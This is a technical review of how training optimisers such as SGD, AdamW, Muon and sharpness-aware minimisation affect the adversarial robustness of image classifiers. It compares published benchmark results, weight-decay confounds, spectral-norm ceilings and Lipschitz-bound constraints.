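Adaptive methods such as Adam and RMSProp scale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. An early comparison, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), found no overall winner in ordinary training. RMSProp gave the most robust network under ℓ∞ attacks, and SGD did under ℓ2 attacks. The RMSProp result is the opposite of what the linear theory predicts for a method close to sign descent. After adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks, SGD was slightly ahead of the adaptive methods. At a radius of 0.3, its network classified 91.5% of attacked inputs correctly, compared with 83.5% for Adagrad, the weakest of the five methods.

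The difference was larger on CIFAR-10. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5% with SGD and momentum, 44.0% with Adam and 42.4% with AdamW. On clean images, the three accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other.

Part of this difference may come from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Pang and colleagues found that robustness depends heavily on the strength of weight decay. On WideResNet-34-10, a larger network trained with SGD, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2% and hardly changed clean accuracy. Both optimisers multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, which was 0.0001 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. If AdamW kept the default weight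 decay of 0.0005, it shrank the weights by less than a thousandth as much per step as SGD.

*Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports an even larger gap. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy was 54.1% with SGD and between 37% and 41% with four adaptive methods. But lowering SGD's weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0003 reduced its accuracy to 48.3%, so a fair comparison would have to tune weight decay for each optimiser.

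### Patterns that the training data do not contain

*Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) proposes a mechanism for this difference in ordinary training. Natural images consist mostly of smooth, low-frequency patterns. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images barely changed test accuracy, so a network can fit the data without learning how to treat those components, and an attacker can exploit whatever weight the network happens to give them.

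A linear model shows how the optimiser affects that weight. Take images of three pixels in which the middle pixel is always the average of its neighbours. Each gradient is a combination of training images, so it has the same property. Suppose the first gradient descent step is proportional to $(3,1,-1)$. Sign descent moves along $(1,1,-1)$ instead, which one can write as

$$(1,1,-1)=\big(\tfrac43,\tfrac13,-\tfrac23\big)-\tfrac13\,(1,-2,1).$$

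The last vector has no effect on the score of any smooth image, because $x_1-2x_2+x_3=0$. But it raises the ℓ2 norm of the weights from 1.53 to 1.73 and the ℓ1 norm from 2.33 to 3, so an ℓ2 attacker can do 13% more damage and an ℓ∞ attacker 29% more. Gradient descent that starts from zero never adds this vector to the weights.

Ma and colleagues analysed a linear regression problem of this kind. Gradient descent left the weight on the missing frequency at its starting value, while sign descent increased it. In a simulation, this increase raised the error under ℓ2 attacks by about 15%. They then added noise to test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band affected all the networks about equally, but noise in higher bands harmed networks trained with Adam or RMSProp more than those trained with SGD.

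They also computed Lipschitz bounds, which limit how far a network's output can move per unit of change in its input. They calculated each bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. SGD gave the smallest bound and the highest average accuracy under noise and attacks on all seven data sets. The table shows results for three of the data sets, averaged over three runs.

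| Data set | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 | 5.8 | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 63.2% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 55.7% | 45.3% |

The bounds explain the differences in accuracy poorly. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound is only 4% higher than SGD's, but Adam's accuracy is 10 points lower.

Adversarial training should weaken the proposed mechanism. The attacker adds the missing patterns to the training images wherever the network responds to them, so the loss penalises that response. Adaptive methods still did worse than SGD in the adversarial training experiments above, so there is probably another cause.

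### Muon on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Yan and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, with 11 million to 303 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They used SGD, AdamW and Muon, a form of spectral descent. The attacker took ten steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The attack radii were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Each run lasted 100 epochs with a batch size of 128, and the learning rate fell tenfold after a third of the run and again after two thirds.

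They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks only. They tested the ResNet-50 on 2,000 images. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, first for the best saved network and then for the network at the end of training.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | **45.8%**, 41.7% | 39.6%, 38.6% | 43.9%, **43.7%** |
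| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1%, 37.2% | 42.5%, 41.4% | **46.7%**, **43.8%** |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1%, 39.2% | 42.6%, 40.9% | **46.6%**, **46.8%** |
| ViT-B | **31.0%**, **26.2%** | 12.1%, 12.9% | 30.4%, 19.9% |
| ViT-L | **34.3%**, **25.6%** | 12.9%, 6.1% | 31.8%, 23.0% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | **22.2%**, 8.4% | 7.6%, 7.3% | 19.0%, **9.3%** |

Muon's best networks beat SGD's on the two WideResNets but did worse elsewhere. Robust overfitting also depended on the architecture. Muon lost little accuracy late in training on the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks but about 10 points on ViT-B and on ImageNet. With a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on WideResNet-34-20, Muon's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Yan and colleagues recommended early stopping, as Rice and colleagues had for SGD.

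AdamW's failure on the vision transformers is weak evidence about sign-based methods in general. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Lion, which also takes sign steps, trained vision transformers well, while SGD did not. The two sets of experiments gave opposite rankings on similar architectures, so the training settings probably matter more than the optimiser's geometry.

### Does the attack's norm matter?

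AdamW approximates sign descent, so in a linear model it suits ℓ1 attacks and is a poor choice against ℓ∞ attacks. If this carried over to deep networks, AdamW should do best relative to SGD under ℓ1 attacks. The next table gives AdamW's accuracy minus SGD's, in percentage points, for networks trained and tested with the same attack. It uses results from the end of training because Yan and colleagues chose the best networks by their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

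| Network | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | −3.1 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | +4.2 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | +1.7 | −4.1 | −4.2 |

The pattern is closer to the opposite. AdamW beat SGD only under ℓ∞ attacks, and only on the larger networks. Muon had the highest accuracy of the three in all nine cases, both under attack and on clean data. The linear theory matches Muon to ℓ2 attacks, but its lead over SGD was not consistently largest under those attacks. Its advantage looks more like a general one in training these networks than the result of a match between the optimiser and the attack.

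Transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the perturbations on a different network, suggest the same. Among the best WideResNet-34-10 networks from ℓ∞ training, the one trained with Muon had 79.8% accuracy under a transferred PGD attack, and the one trained with SGD had 76.4%. But the Muon network's clean accuracy was also about 3 points higher, and the attack lowered each network's accuracy by between 3 and 4 points.

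### How strong was the SGD baseline?

Muon's lead on the WideResNets depends on unusually weak results for SGD. Pang and colleagues had trained nearly the same three convolutional networks with SGD, also without extra data and with the same batch size, weight decay and attack radius. The table compares accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks for the best saved networks.

| Network | SGD, Pang and colleagues | SGD, Yan and colleagues | Muon, Yan and colleagues |
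|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 | 48.5% | 45.8% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2% | 44.1% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 53.3% | 41.1% | 46.6% |

In the older experiments, larger networks were more robust. In the newer ones, SGD got worse as the networks grew, which suggests that its settings did not suit the larger networks. Yan and colleagues give a single initial learning rate of 1.0 for these networks, which is ten times what Pang and colleagues used for SGD and 10,000 times what they used for AdamW. The older runs also kept the learning rate high for 100 of their 110 epochs, while the newer ones first cut it after about 33. Robust overfitting usually begins soon after the first cut.

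The strength of the attack does not explain the difference. The second column comes from AutoAttack, while Yan and colleagues say they used APGD for their main results. Their separate AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10 match the APGD results to two decimal places for all three optimisers. AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all of them, so such a match would be unlikely if the tests differed. The main results may therefore already come from AutoAttack. Even under a weaker attack, PGD with 100 steps, Muon's WideResNet-34-10 reached 49.4%, below the 52.2% that the older SGD network reached under AutoAttack.

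Yan and colleagues also do not report repeated runs with different random seeds or a systematic search for each optimiser's learning rate. Random sampling of the 10,000 test images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the 0.6-point difference between SGD and Muon on ViT-B is too small to interpret. Repeated runs are needed to confirm the larger differences on the WideResNets. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing the best saved network may introduce some bias.

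On ImageNet, the learning rate was 1.0 for SGD but 0.0001 for Muon and AdamW. If the weight decay was 0.0005, as on CIFAR-10, it shrank Muon's weights by at most 5% over the run of about a million steps, while SGD applies that much decay in about 100 steps. Muon would then have trained with almost no weight decay, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that it scales badly. Yan and colleagues regarded the ImageNet experiment as a pilot and called for more tuning.

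Even a well-tuned comparison would not show whether an optimiser improves sample efficiency unless it varied the number of training images. It would also have to compare the optimisers at equal training loss, because Muon's training loss fell faster than that of SGD or AdamW. An optimiser can reach higher test accuracy after a fixed number of epochs because it fits the attacked images better, or because it finds a better solution among those that fit them.

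### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Yan and colleagues also trained WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B with SAM. The WideResNet's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 46.1% at its best and 46.2% at the end of training, so it showed no robust overfitting. With Muon, accuracy was 46.7% at its best but fell to 43.8%. The ViT-B trained with SAM reached 28.1% and ended at 28.5%, while the one trained with Muon fell from 30.4% to 19.9%. After training with a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, the best WideResNet-34-10 trained with SAM classified 40.6% of test images correctly under every type of attack, compared with 37.9% for Muon and 37.7% for SGD.

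SAM needs two gradients for every step, which nearly doubles the computation in ordinary training. In adversarial training it adds only about 9%, because the ten-step attack already needs ten gradients and SAM raises the total from 11 to 12. The times measured by Yan and colleagues roughly agree with this estimate. Their run on WideResNet-34-10 took 18.8 hours with SAM, 12% longer than the 16.8 hours with Muon. Muon adds about 1% to SGD's training time on WideResNet-34-20.

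SAM and adversarial training solve similar problems, since one perturbs the weights and the other the inputs. Yan and colleagues cite *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) as support for the view that SAM can improve robustness. As with an attack on the inputs, one has to choose a norm for the perturbation. For a small radius $\rho$,

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(\theta+v)\;\approx\;L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_* ,$$

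so SAM approximately adds the dual norm of the gradient to the loss. Standard SAM uses the ℓ2 norm. If a layer's gradient matrix has singular values 3 and 1, the worst perturbation of size $\rho$ raises the loss by $\sqrt{10}\,\rho\approx3.16\rho$. With the spectral norm, the singular values add up and the increase is $4\rho$.

Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, varied this norm and the optimiser separately on ImageNet. Perturbing the weights in the spectral norm helped most when Muon was the optimiser, and this combination had the best validation accuracy on both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The choice of optimiser mattered less with the usual ℓ2 perturbation. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) also combines SAM with Muon, using momentum to guide the perturbation. Adversarial training with such a combination is a natural next experiment, since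 SAM reduced the late overfitting that Muon showed.

### The spectral-norm ceiling

Yan and colleagues proposed that Muon helps because it limits how large each layer's spectral norm can become. In each step, weight decay $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$ multiply the weight matrix $W$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, and Muon then adds a matrix whose spectral norm is about 1, times $\eta$. Therefore

$$\|W_{\text{new}}\|_\sigma\;\le\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W\|_\sigma+\eta ,$$

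where $\|\cdot\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm. The right side equals $\|W\|_\sigma$ when the norm is $1/\lambda$, so a norm that starts below this value can never exceed it. With $\lambda=0.0005$, the ceiling is 2,000, or about 2,200 after allowing for the approximations in Muon's update.

This ceiling is far too high to guarantee robustness. If every layer of a plain ReLU network were at the ceiling, the right class's score for a CIFAR-10 image would have to exceed every other by about 10 million in a two-layer network, or $2.5\times10^{33}$ in a ten-layer one, for the image to be provably safe from ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. The ceiling did not restrict training in the experiments, where the largest norms were about 55. Yan and colleagues describe it as a guarantee of stability, not a certificate of robustness.

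The measured norms also do not explain the rankings. SGD often had smaller spectral norms than Muon, although SGD, unlike Muon, puts no ceiling on them. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest norms of the three and the lowest accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

The condition number, a layer's largest singular value divided by its smallest, fits the results on that network better. It stayed near 5 with SGD and Muon but rose to about 50 with AdamW. This is a correlation across three optimisers. A low condition number also isn't specific to Muon, since SGD kept it low without making the singular values of its updates equal.

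### Limiting the Lipschitz bound directly

A much lower ceiling on the spectral norm of the weights can make a network provably less sensitive to its input. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) describes a way to enforce such a ceiling with Muon. After each step, the method reduces large singular values $\sigma$ of the weight matrices and leaves small ones almost unchanged, by replacing $\sigma$ with $\tau=\sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$ and then $\tau$ with $\tau+\alpha\tau^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.37, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. Because Muon's updates have a known spectral norm, $\alpha$ can be chosen to offset the largest possible growth from each step, which keeps the norm of the weights below any chosen limit.

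They compared two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45% clean accuracy. The network trained with Muon and this constraint had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The constrained network lost accuracy much more slowly as ℓ2 attacks grew stronger, even though neither network was trained on adversarial examples.

The bounds use the root-mean-square size of inputs and outputs. Converted to ℓ2 distances, they imply that an input change of length 0.5 can shift the difference between two class scores by at most about 0.6 in the constrained network and about 300 in the other. The smaller bound can therefore guarantee that some predictions will stay the same under an input change of that size. But the networks differ in both optimiser and constraint, so the experiment does not show how much Muon contributed.

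Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 fully connected networks and 800 small transformers with different optimisers and constraints. With the same kind of constraint, such as weight decay, Muon reached a given validation loss with a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW did. They did not measure accuracy under attack in these runs, and a lower bound does not always mean more robustness.

Low bounds on sensitivity reduce accuracy in large networks. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained one. Matching the unconstrained accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$, which guarantees nothing in practice. The network's actual sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest activation in a sample of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained network.

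A penalty can also control singular values without Muon. *SpecFormer* penalises the largest singular values in a vision transformer's attention layers, and in its experiments it was more robust to attacks on CIFAR and ImageNet than competing methods.
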